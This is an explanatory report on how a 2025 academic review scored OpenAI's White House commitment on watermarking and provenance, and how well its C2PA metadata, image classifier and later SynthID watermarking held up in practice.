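# OpenAI's score on watermarking and provenance in Stanford researchers' 2025 review of the White House AI commitments

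## What did OpenAI promise, and how did the researchers score it?

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. It scored 100% on this promise and 83.3% (25 out of 30 points) across all eight promises it made, the highest overall score of the 16 companies that signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, calculated these scores by comparing each company's promises with what it had published about its own conduct.

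Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on this promise, many by default because their main models don't make audio or images. OpenAI sells systems that make both, and the researchers gave it full marks for its own statements about watermarking, a detector for its images, and its membership in a standards group.

### The promise

The Biden administration announced the commitments on July 21, 2023, with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the full text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and OpenAI adopted the same list, word for word, in its post *Moving AI governance forward*.

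In the fifth item on the list, the provenance commitment, companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for the audio and visual content their systems create. They also agreed to build tools or APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests) that determine whether a piece of content came from their own system. And they pledged to work with other companies and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a shared technical framework for telling AI-made audio and images apart from what users make themselves.

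The White House did not define its technical terms. Provenance is information about where content came from and how someone made or edited it. Metadata is data stored in a file alongside the content, like the date and camera model in a photograph, and is one common way to carry provenance. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the content itself that marks its origin. A detection classifier is a model that estimates how likely content is to have come from a given generator, without needing metadata or a watermark.

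The "and/or" in the commitment lets a company rely on metadata alone, which can be stripped from a file, or on a watermark alone, which editing can destroy. The word "robust" presumably rules out the weakest versions of either, but the White House attached no test to it. It didn't list the edits a mark has to survive or set a maximum error rate for detectors.

### Where the promise stops

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those commitments therefore exclude DALL-E 2 but cover OpenAI's more capable successor, DALL-E 3.

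It is harder to say which audio models count as more powerful, because the list has no audio model to compare them with. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien interpreted the commitments as aimed at frontier models, which they described as general-purpose. On that reading, a specialised voice generator might fall outside the promise. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the White House's use of DALL-E 2 as an example, since DALL-E 2 only makes images.

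The duty to mark content applied only to in-scope systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so companies did not have to mark the output of older products. The promise also set no deadline for developing the watermarking system.

The White House also excluded audiovisual material that is "readily distinguishable from reality" or designed to be easily recognised as the product of a company's AI, such as "the default voices of AI assistants". ChatGPT's default voices therefore appear exempt, while a model that imitates a particular person's voice does not. The reasoning is debatable, since a lifelike default voice in a short clip may fool someone who has never used the assistant, but the example explicitly covers such voices.

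Under the White House commitments, whichever method a company uses, the mark should name the service or model that created the content but need not identify the user. A label reading only "made with AI" would fall short because it wouldn't show whose AI was used.

The commitment covers only audio and visual content, so OpenAI's research on marking ChatGPT's writing falls outside it. This can be confusing because *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House's summary when eight more companies signed in September 2023, referred to users knowing "when content is AI-generated" without mentioning audio or images. Read alone, that would include essays and emails. The detailed terms for the same group, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), cover only audio and visual content, in the same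 words as in July.

The September terms did change which models the commitments covered. The July version, which OpenAI signed, set the threshold at the industry frontier, while the September version set it at each company's own most advanced model. This matters a little for the scoring because the researchers drew on the September wording when they decided to judge each company by a single flagship model on indicators that concerned a specific model.

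No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments, and the White House set no penalty for falling short. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, noted the lack of detail about who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

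### The study

Four researchers did the scoring themselves: Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Jennifer Wang of Brown and Kayla Huang of Harvard. They posted the study as a preprint in August 2025 and revised it in September. An abridged version appeared on October 15 in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society.

OpenAI's provenance score is 100% in both the preprint and the proceedings, and its total is 83.3% in both. Some of its rivals' totals moved. In the running text of the September preprint, Anthropic and Microsoft are level with OpenAI at 83.3%, but the points in the preprint's own tables add up to only 24 for Anthropic and 22 for Microsoft. In the proceedings Wang and colleagues gave the two companies 80.0% and 73.3%, which matches those sums. OpenAI's lead is therefore real but amounts to one point. (The preprint also has an 85% under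 OpenAI's name. That is the average of its eight commitment scores, a calculation in which a commitment with two indicators weighs as much as one with seven.)

Starting from the White House's wording, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each scored 1 or 0, with two to seven indicators per commitment. With 16 companies, that made 480 company-indicator pairs to score. Apple, the sixteenth company, signed in July 2024.

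The researchers used only evidence that the companies had deliberately disclosed about themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argued that this was fair because a company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. The drawback for provenance is that if an independent laboratory had shown that a company's watermark vanished after light editing, the finding could not have lowered the company's score.

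The researchers collected documents by hand and supplemented them with an automated search for each pairing of company and indicator. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and reviewed the linked documents themselves. Such a search is suited to finding actions that deserve credit but likely to miss failures. The researchers stopped gathering information on December 31, 2024, so nothing OpenAI released or withdrew after that date affects its score.

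Two of the researchers then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on a final score. The researchers called the 75.6% figure substantial agreement. It is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to how unevenly companies document what they do.

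### The four tests

Four of the 30 indicators cover the provenance commitment. The researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator and refined it as disagreements came up during scoring.

| Indicator | What the companies agreed to | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Robust provenance or watermarking for audio from any public system in scope, if introduced after the watermarking system | The company has developed and put into use provenance or watermarking for audio from any of its public AI models |
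| Visual content | The same, for visual content | The same, for visual content |
| Detection tools | Tools or APIs to determine whether a particular piece of content came from the company's system | The company develops tools that verify whether content came from its own products |
| Shared standards | Work with peers and standards bodies, as appropriate, on a framework for telling user-made from AI-made content | The company collaborates with others on a standard technical framework for authenticating content |

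The criteria are easier to meet than the promise. The names of the audio and visual indicators include "robust", but the tests for them don't mention it, so a fragile watermark could earn the same point as a durable one. The White House commitment covers content created by "any of their publicly available systems within scope", which most naturally means every such system, but the "any" in the criterion might require only a single marked product.

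The criteria also omit the required identifier of the service or model. A company gets credit for a detection tool once it has developed one, regardless of how accurate the tool is or who can use it, even though the commitment's heading refers to mechanisms that "enable users to understand" what they are looking at.

Some of this leniency was deliberate. Wang and colleagues wrote that they gave points for constructive steps that met a "minimum viable standard for public accountability", even where a company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The choice is defensible because the government had set no threshold, and stricter tests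 would have required the researchers to invent one. Their first recommendation to policymakers is that future commitments should state what evidence counts as success.

A score of 1 means the researchers found company documents that satisfied the criterion. They did not test any watermark or detector themselves. A score of 0 means they did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill several of the others privately and still score 0 on them.

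OpenAI's five zeros, all on other commitments, include one where the researchers judged the evidence too thin and one where they reported finding none. The first was for reporting limitations, because the documentation for its o1 model described various safety challenges without fully describing what the model does badly. The second was for insider threat detection, meaning a programme to catch staff who might steal or leak a model. The researchers wrote "No evidence found" and listed as their source a 2024 article about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees.

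## Why did OpenAI receive full marks?

OpenAI received all four points based on one of its own blog posts. Wang and colleagues cited *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which OpenAI published on May 7 and updated that August, for every indicator of the provenance commitment. In the post, OpenAI described how it was marking its images and audio, and announced that it was joining the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the group behind an open standard for signed metadata about a file's origin.

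| Point | The researchers' reason | What OpenAI described in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | "Tamper-resistant watermarking" on OpenAI's audiovisual content | A watermark in Voice Engine, a custom voice model then in a limited research preview |
| Visual content | The same sentence as for audio | C2PA metadata on all DALL·E 3 images made in ChatGPT or through the API |
| Detection tools | A tool that predicts how likely it is that DALL·E 3 made an image | An image classifier, open on application to a first group of testers |
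| Shared standards | OpenAI joined C2PA and is working on its standard | A seat on C2PA's steering committee |

### Where the reasons and the post differ

The reason given for the visual point misdescribes what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI mentioned "tamper-resistant watermarking" in a passage about methods it was developing in addition to C2PA, and its example was audio. The only product it named as having a watermark was Voice Engine. For images it described metadata, and it planned to use the same for its video generator, Sora, once Sora launched broadly. It conceded that people can remove this metadata, although they can't easily fake it. The researchers' word "audiovisual" may come from the August update, in which OpenAI said it had prioritized provenance for audiovisual content over text.

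OpenAI still earns the visual point because the criterion accepted either provenance or watermarking, and images from DALL·E 3, a public model, carried provenance metadata. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft its visual point for attaching provenance metadata to AI output. The error therefore affects the explanation but not the score. Someone who consults the study to find out what OpenAI does could still wrongly conclude that its images carried a mark designed to be hard to remove.

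The audio reason fits the post better because Voice Engine did have a watermark, though it's unclear whether a model in limited preview counts as "publicly available". The detection tool worked only on images, and OpenAI opened it to groups such as research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits, but the criterion didn't require public access or a tool for audio. On shared standards, OpenAI took its committee seat the day the post was published, so the post is better evidence that a collaboration was starting than that it had produced anything.

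The researchers judged another announcement in the same post more strictly. OpenAI said it was joining Microsoft in a $2 million fund for AI education and understanding. Wang and colleagues considered the fund under a separate commitment to help citizens understand AI, and gave OpenAI a zero. In their view, the fund supported understanding of what AI can do but left out its nature, limitations and impact. They required full coverage of those topics, but for provenance they accepted a mark on a single product.

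### Full marks were common

In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, a letter from the week after the July 2023 announcement, AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng complained that most of the promises were too vague to measure. But he thought the one on watermarking was "concrete and actionable", and that it would show whether the White House's soft approach to regulation worked.

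Nearly all of the 16 companies earned the study's provenance points. The audio point went to 14 companies, and each of the other three went to 15. By comparison, the average point across all 30 indicators went to 8.5 companies.

Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI got all four points by default because they don't make audio or images. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that many companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously". The average score on the commitment was 92.2%. For the eight companies that do make audio or images, the paper's text gives an average of 83.9%, although its own scores (six at 100%, one at 75% and one at 0%) average 84.4%. Either figure is higher than the average on any other commitment. Without Apple, which scored 0%, the average for this group would be 96.4%.

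These default points did not create OpenAI's overall lead, because Anthropic, one point behind, also received all four provenance points by default. If the researchers had left the commitment out, OpenAI would have had 21 points out of 26 and Anthropic 20.

The evidence for the eight remaining companies varies a lot. In the table, "Content Credentials" refers to the signed origin records attached to a file under the C2PA standard.

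| Company | Score | Basis for the audio decision | Basis for the visual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 100% | A web app for adding Content Credentials to creators' work | The same app, plus support in its Firefly image model |
| Amazon | 100% | Its flagship, Nova, has no audio | A digital watermark on every Nova image and video |
| Google | 100% | SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark | SynthID |
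| Meta | 100% | AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking speech | Visible labels on photorealistic AI images |
| Microsoft | 100% | A watermark on speech from its personal voice feature | Provenance metadata |
| OpenAI | 100% | "Tamper-resistant watermarking" | "Tamper-resistant watermarking" |
| Stability AI | 75% | No evidence found | Content Credentials in its API |
| Apple | 0% | No evidence found | A plan to label images in metadata, with no evidence that it had done so |

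Meta's audio point looks weaker than OpenAI's. The criterion required a company to develop a marking system and use it, but the source for AudioSeal is a research publication, and the researchers named no public Meta product whose audio carried the mark. OpenAI had at least built its watermark into a particular model. Adobe's audio point is also odd, because its app lets people sign their own recordings, which is different from marking AI-generated audio.

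Apple scored zero, which shows that stating a plan wasn't enough to earn points. Apple had also signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while OpenAI had signed more than 17 months before. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, lost only the audio point. It wasn't on C2PA's steering committee, but it earned the standards point by working with the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related industry coalition, and adopting C2PA's metadata standard.

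A company could therefore score 100% by putting an invisible watermark on everything its main image model produced, by attaching removable metadata, or by having no relevant products. OpenAI scored higher than Apple and Stability AI, but its full marks don't show that it did more than any of the other 13 companies.

### The flagship rule

The study's flagship model for OpenAI was o1, a reasoning model that answers in text. For provenance, the researchers judged OpenAI on DALL·E 3 and the company's other work, and gave it four points, or 100%. OpenAI would have received the same score by default if they had judged only o1, just as Cohere did with Command R+.

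Looking at the real products was the better choice. The White House had cited an OpenAI image generator as an example of the frontier, so it would have been strange to treat image marking as irrelevant to OpenAI. The criteria for audio and visual content also refer to "any" of a company's publicly available AI models and don't mention flagships. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that other models might fall within the commitments.

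The researchers didn't make the same choice for every company. Amazon got its audio point because Nova has no audio, but Stability AI got a zero for audio even though its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, is an image generator. The only explanation given was a lack of evidence, though the researchers may have had another of its products in mind. Apple's flagship was a set of language models, so the reasoning that gave Nvidia 100% would have given Apple 100% too. For seven of the eight companies with default scores (all except Anthropic), the only stated reason is that their flagship models don't make audio or images, which leaves open whether any of their other models do.

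None of this affects OpenAI's number, although a test of whether every public OpenAI system in scope carried a mark might have.

### Was the scoring too generous?

Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps partly because the White House had set no threshold, and partly to hold all 16 companies to a consistent baseline. They preferred yes-or-no scoring because it breaks a broad promise into questions that scorers can answer, and because scorers have less room for personal judgement when they need only agree on one cutoff. They acknowledged that such scores are "potentially reductive". They also published a justification for each score, which readers who disagree with the criteria can use to rescore the companies.

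The missing threshold is a good reason to grade a promise like "advancing privacy" leniently, and most of the researchers' examples of vague language come from that part of the commitments. It is a weaker reason to grade provenance leniently. The researchers would have had to decide what "robust" meant, but they could have checked for the required identifier of the service or model without making up a standard.

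The four provenance indicators don't measure coverage or robustness, and their yes-or-no format is only part of the reason. As Wang and colleagues noted, a larger number of small yes-or-no indicators can add up to a finer score. They could have asked separately whether all of a company's image products carry a mark, whether the mark is hard to remove, and whether the public can use the detector. Judging from the May 2024 post alone, DALL·E 3 would have done well on coverage, since OpenAI was adding metadata to all the model's images in ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI would have failed on removal by its own account, and its classifier would have failed on public access.

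Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments were announced, reported a similar complaint about the commitments in general. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. His main example was bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. He said OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2023 announcement and gave the company the point for including AI systems in its bounty programme, on the grounds that it had expanded the programme to cover "model issues". An outside expert and the study's scorers therefore disagreed about whether a public programme covered model issues, which is a reason for caution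 about points that depend on a company's own description.

The researchers' recommendations would remove some of these problems. They asked for precise wording and argued that governments should target commitments at particular companies or layers of the AI supply chain. Their example was the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), which means little for companies that mostly don't build models. Provenance is at least as clear an example. Palantir, a data-analysis company, got four of its 14 points for not generating audio or images, and another three for not being a frontier model developer. Scoring such indicators as "not applicable" would have avoided this, even without better-targeted commitments.

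Their other recommendation was that commitments should enable public verification. A company might, for example, publish a transparency report six months after signing that lists what it did for each promise and whether it would have done it anyway. OpenAI's post documents several measures but doesn't show that the White House promise caused any of them. Wang and colleagues praised a web page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, though they added that such a page doesn't prove the actions are sufficient. They also found that some companies gave themselves too much credit. Salesforce, for instance, cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

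### Other assessments

An earlier review reached a similar verdict on watermarking, though it too relied on what companies reported about themselves. For the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkilä (2024) asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers added commentary. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found that companies had made more progress on technical measures, including watermarking, than on sharing information and reporting publicly. The two reviews' agreement only mildly supports the score, since neither tested a watermark.

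Wang and colleagues gave both OpenAI and Google 100%, but OpenAI does less well on watermarking in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition's watermarking indicator covers real-world use, the accuracy and robustness of detection, adherence to standards, and public access to detection tools. The entry for OpenAI's images is "No watermarking (C2PA metadata)", with a note that people can remove the metadata by accident or on purpose. Google's entry is "Yes (SynthID)", and the institute listed strong watermark protection among Google DeepMind's highlights.

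The image entry matches OpenAI's May 2024 post more closely than the study's phrase about tamper-resistant watermarking does, but it may be outdated. Although the index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, the entry still refers to DALL·E 3 and cites an OpenAI page that it dates to 2025.

The index also differs from the White House promise by including text and leaving out audio. OpenAI's entry for text is "No", so part of its weaker showing concerns something it never promised the White House. The institute's reviewers did not grade watermarking separately. They gave OpenAI a C for "current harms", a category of nine indicators that also covers safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. Google DeepMind also got a C in that category, despite its stronger watermarking entry.

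## How well did OpenAI's image metadata and detection classifier work?

OpenAI widely attached origin records to its images and videos in 2024, but anyone could remove them, and in tests in 2025 and 2026 social media platforms usually did so on upload. Its detection classifier didn't need those records and did well in OpenAI's own test, but about half its flags could be wrong in a plausible mix of images, and only selected testers could use it. In 2026 OpenAI addressed some of these weaknesses with an invisible watermark for images and a public verification tool.

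### How Content Credentials work

DALL·E 3's metadata followed the C2PA standard, in which software attaches a signed record, or manifest, to a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification explains the process using a camera. For an image generator the steps are much the same:

1. The generator's software writes a set of statements about the image, which C2PA calls assertions. For DALL·E 3, these covered the app and tool that made the image, and actions such as edits or a change of file format.
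2. The software computes hashes from the image data and adds them to the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so it ties the record to one particular image.
3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, in this case OpenAI.
4. The software embeds the whole manifest in the image file.
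5. Someone who wants to check the image opens it in a validator, such as the Content Credentials Verify website. The validator checks the signature, the certificate and the assertions, including the hashes, and displays the record.

A valid signature is good evidence that OpenAI issued the record and that nobody has since altered the protected parts of the file. It doesn't show that the image is truthful or that its caption is right. C2PA offers evidence only of provenance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provenance from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events.

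The record is also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip it. An image without a record might be an ordinary photograph, an image from another company's generator, or a DALL·E 3 image that has lost its metadata. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious to deter people from removing it. That would only make sense if genuine photographs carried metadata too, which would require most cameras and websites to cooperate.

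Even an intact record may be less reliable than it looks. Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed the security of C2PA versions 2.2 to 2.4 and tested several validators. In one example, someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. The team also found that attackers could replace a record's timestamp without detection. C2PA's specification describes a photograph's manifest as remaining valid indefinitely, but an unchanged image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later.

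These flaws probably matter less for OpenAI's labels than for a camera's. A forger usually has more to gain from passing off an AI image as a photograph than from faking an OpenAI label, though a fake label could help discredit a real photograph. Removing the label was the more serious problem for OpenAI because it required no forgery.

### What OpenAI marked in 2024

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. In August, after giving ChatGPT users a way to edit those images, OpenAI announced that the metadata would record the edits too. Its example was a picture of a caterpillar edited to add a Santa hat. The picture's metadata listed the later changes and named DALL·E as the tool, so it also met the White House's requirement to identify the service or model.

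In a March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on AI, OpenAI acknowledged that metadata methods were "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors". It added that their usefulness depended greatly on whether browsers and platforms supported them. Such a system would be hard to call "robust" in the White House's sense, even if it fully covered DALL·E 3.

OpenAI extended the metadata to video when it launched Sora, its video generator, on December 9, 2024, three weeks before the Stanford-led researchers stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) stated that all Sora videos came with C2PA metadata, as the company had promised in May. The *Sora System Card* (2024) also listed a visible, moving watermark that was on by default and an internal search tool for checking whether a video came from Sora.

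Paying users could download videos without the visible watermark, because artists in an early trial had said it interfered with their work. If one of those videos then lost its metadata, outsiders had no visible or C2PA mark left to check, and only OpenAI's investigators could search for a match.

### The detection classifier

The classifier was meant to compensate for the weakness of metadata. It analyzed the image itself, so it could still work on a screenshot. OpenAI announced the classifier in October 2023, before the company began adding C2PA metadata. According to the case study, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images in early internal tests, and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression.

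The May 2024 post gave more useful figures because it separated missed images from false alarms. In an internal test of an early version, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images that weren't AI-generated. It did worse on images from other AI models, flagging about 5–10% of them as DALL·E 3's. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect, but OpenAI said other modifications could reduce performance.

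How much a flag is worth depends on what people feed into the classifier. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 come from DALL·E 3, 900 come from other AI models and 9,000 aren't AI-generated. The mix is invented, but it is plausible for a newsroom that checks pictures from many sources. Using 0.5% as the rate for non-AI images, the results would be:

| Where the images came from | Images | Share flagged | Flags |
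|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| Other AI models | 900 | 5–10% | 45–90 |
| Not AI-generated | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 188–233 |

The classifier would correctly flag 98 of the newsroom's DALL·E 3 images and miss two. It would also wrongly flag 90 to 135 other images, so only 42–52% of its flags would be right.

A flag is more likely to be right when DALL·E 3 images are more common. If the newsroom's batch had 1,000 of them, along with 900 images from other models and 8,100 that weren't AI-generated, about 88–92% of flags would be right. If the editor only wanted to know whether a picture was AI-generated, 76–81% of the flags in the original batch would be right. But the White House promise was about identifying content from the company's own system, so an image from another model counts as a false positive.

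OpenAI also conceded in its case study that the classifier did not inherently let the public see where an image came from, since OpenAI would decide who could use it. The company worried that people would trust the results too much. In July 2023, it had withdrawn a classifier for AI-written text because of low accuracy and concerns that people were relying on it for consequential decisions. It therefore limited the image classifier to selected testers.

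OpenAI's caution was reasonable given how many false positives the classifier could produce. But it also meant that ordinary people couldn't use the classifier to check suspicious images in 2024, though the study's criterion didn't require that.

### Did Sora 2 keep the promise about metadata?

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a more capable video model, with a social video app. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), all Sora videos contained C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark.

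The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) confirmed that a video its reporters made with Sora had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, but reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the credentials nor the visible watermark. OpenAI made a narrower promise in its *Sora 2 System Card* than in its launch post, limiting these measures to "First-party" products, meaning its own site and app.

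In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user who tested downloads from the Sora website reported that videos with the visible watermark had no C2PA metadata, while videos that a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan downloaded without the watermark did have it. The user checked the files with both the official Verify website and C2PA's command-line tool. This is one person's test of one way of downloading videos, and the Post's video shows that at least some Sora files did have credentials. Still, the result casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that all of them did.

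The visible watermark became less common. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said only that "many outputs" carried one, though it still promised metadata on every video. Services that removed the visible watermark had appeared online soon after Sora 2's launch. OpenAI closed the Sora product on April 26, 2026.

### What happened to the metadata on social media

Platforms can keep a Content Credential in the file, so that anyone who downloads the post can inspect it, or they can read it on upload and show viewers a label. They have become better at labelling but still discard most credentials.

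The Post's reporters uploaded their Sora video to eight platforms in October 2025. All eight removed the credentials, even those owned by C2PA members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only YouTube labeled the video, and viewers had to click to open the description to see the notice, "Altered or synthetic content". The test used a single video and default settings.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. For an audit in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. For the March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled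 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

OpenAI's content did better than those averages on some platforms. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary of the March audit by the news industry standards body IPTC, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of it. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's relatively simple C2PA records but not Google's more complex ones. Instagram seemed to look for a different type of metadata, which Meta used for its own images, and not to read C2PA at all. OpenAI couldn't change what Instagram read, but it could have made its images easier to recognise by attaching both types of metadata, as IPTC recommended AI companies do.

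The results had changed again by September. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools. They uploaded them all to Instagram, TikTok and X, but only the videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The OpenAI content was a ChatGPT image and a Sora 2 video made through OpenAI's developer playground. Instagram and X labelled both, TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube didn't label the video, so four of the seven OpenAI uploads were labelled.

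YouTube's failure to label the Sora video is surprising. The file had valid C2PA metadata when the researchers uploaded it, and YouTube had announced earlier in the year that AI labels would be permanent when this metadata showed a video to be fully AI-made, as reported in The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. But the test included only one OpenAI video, so this could have been a one-off failure.

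When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone. Only the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read survived, presumably because these included watermarks in the content itself.

These uploads were an easy test because the researchers left the marks in place. They also searched for public posts using terms such as "war" and "politician", and in this separate sample they identified 43 realistic deepfakes from any source. Only 14 had a platform's AI label. Some creators may have removed the marks before posting, and others may have used tools that never added any.

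### What changed in 2026

OpenAI first reported an invisible watermark for its images in April 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on April 21, described the watermark as "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific" and said that OpenAI had internal tools to help trace images to its products. The card didn't name the technology or give the public a way to check for the mark. It also said that OpenAI was continuing to use C2PA metadata through C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products that use the standard.

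OpenAI went further on May 19. In OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company announced three changes:

- C2PA had certified OpenAI as a "Conforming Generator Product", which was meant to help platforms recognise its metadata and pass it on.
- Images from ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex would carry Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark as well as metadata.
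- Anyone could upload an image to a preview of a new verification tool, which looked for both signals.

The Future of Life Institute's July entry saying that OpenAI's images had no watermark was therefore out of date.

Certification is the least convincing of the three changes. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's certification programme relied largely on companies' own reports and didn't examine how a product worked or its source code. Certification also can't stop a platform from deleting metadata.

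SynthID addresses that problem more directly because its signal is in the pixels and can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. The two methods complement each other, since metadata can record how someone made and edited an image, while a watermark carries less information. In the September 2026 upload test, Google's Gemini found SynthID in the image from ChatGPT, so another company's tool could read OpenAI's mark. Google then launched a public website for checking whether content came from its own AI or its partners' tools, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

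OpenAI's verification tool looks for marks that OpenAI added, whereas the 2024 classifier judged whether an image resembled the output of a particular model. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that the metadata check is positive only if a valid record lists OpenAI as its issuer and includes an AI-generation action. An image signed by a camera or another AI company doesn't produce a positive result. The watermark check is separate, so an image can test positive on one check and negative on the other.

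If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive. The image could be from another company's model, or it could be an OpenAI image with missing metadata and a damaged watermark. It could also predate the watermark. DALL·E 3 images from 2024, the kind that earned OpenAI its visual point in the study, have no watermark, so the tool can't identify them once their metadata is gone. The old classifier was built to detect such images.

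The new tool should make fewer false attributions than the classifier, since other companies' images normally won't contain OpenAI's marks. But OpenAI published less about the tool's accuracy than it did about the classifier's. In a June 2026 help page, OpenAI said errors "can happen, but they are rare", without giving a rate. The May announcement gave no figures for how often the watermark survives editing. The September upload test is encouraging, but it included only three images and one video with SynthID, and only one of those images was from OpenAI.

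OpenAI added audio support and an API to the tool in July and PDF support later, but as of November 2026 it still didn't list video among the files the tool could check. The Sora 2 video in the September test had C2PA metadata but no SynthID or visible watermark. For video, OpenAI was still relying on the kind of metadata it had described in 2024 as easy to evade.

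## Did OpenAI's audio tools earn the point, and what of text?

OpenAI's audio point looks generous by the study's own criterion, although nothing OpenAI published shows that it broke its promise on audio. The study gave the point for a watermark in a voice-cloning preview that only selected partners could use, and OpenAI didn't say whether its publicly available speech tools used the same watermark. In July 2026, OpenAI began watermarking audio from ChatGPT and the API and let the public check for the watermark. In October it began watermarking text, which the promise never covered. Text watermarking is on by default only in the EU, where the law now requires it.

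### Voice Engine and its watermark

Voice Engine is a text-to-speech model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts. It generates speech by starting with random noise and gradually removing it until the result resembles how the speaker would say the text. It needs no extra training on that speaker.

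OpenAI developed the model in late 2022 and began testing custom voices privately with a few partners about a year later. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) described some of the partners' uses. HeyGen, a video company, translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. Doctors at Lifespan, a US health system, used a video recorded for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

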